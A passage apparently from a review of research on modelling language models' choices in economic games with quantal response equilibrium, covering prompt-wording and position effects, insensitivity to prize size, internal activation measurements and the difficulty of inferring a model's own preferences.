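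Wording also affected GPT-4o-mini, which bluffed in 8% of the relevant cases under the original instructions and in about two thirds under plainer descriptions of the same incentives. Claude Haiku stayed near 59% throughout. Anyone inferring payoffs from these frequencies would conclude that rewording the rules had changed GPT-4o-mini's objectives. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also withdrew some of their earlier estimates because two models had often returned empty answers, which the software had replaced with a fixed move. The λ fitted to those moves described the software's behaviour.

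In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 decisions from six deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They compared the logit equilibrium with a version that lets the players' choices depend on each other. The correlated version fitted play between AI models better overall, which is unsurprising because it has an adjustable parameter for every action of every player, while the logit version has at most one per player. The logit version did better in human–AI games that the researchers constructed so that the players' choices were independent, as the logit version assumes.

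Even if quantal response fits a language model's choices well, the model may not be weighing payoffs with random errors. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a version of matching pennies, and varied the actions' letter labels and their order in the prompt. In the symmetric version, Gemma 4 played one role 1,440 times with reasoning on, and chose the first-listed action every time. Its overall frequencies were one half only because each action came first in half the prompts. If Foster had always used the same order, the log-odds would have implied an enormous payoff difference between two equally good actions.

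The size of the prizes also had less effect than a fixed λ would predict. Multiplying all the prizes by ten multiplies the log-odds by ten, so a logit follower who chose an action 70% of the time would then choose it 99.98% of the time. In Foster's experiment, a tenfold increase changed each model's average share by at most 4.4 percentage points.

When the follower is a language model, researchers can also examine its internal activity. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, gave four models 144 two-by-two games and measured how their choices changed with the payoff advantage of the action that theory prescribes. Three models responded about twice as strongly as people did, and the fourth responded about as strongly as people. The researchers also found patterns of internal activity that tracked this advantage.

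Two of the models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, chose almost identically. Only in the instruction-tuned version did a stronger internal signal go with more frequent choice of the prescribed action, after controlling for the payoff advantage. The same behaviour can therefore come from different planners, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, and internal measurements may help to tell them apart. These measurements can also mislead, because a detectable signal may play no part in the choice.

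Even the known payment is less useful for a language model than for a person. Foster paid out no money, so the dollars were only numbers in a prompt, and the model's responses show how it treats stated prizes. To learn what a model itself prefers, a researcher would have to leave out the payoffs, let the model choose between outcomes that take effect, and check that its choices stay the same when the wording and order change.
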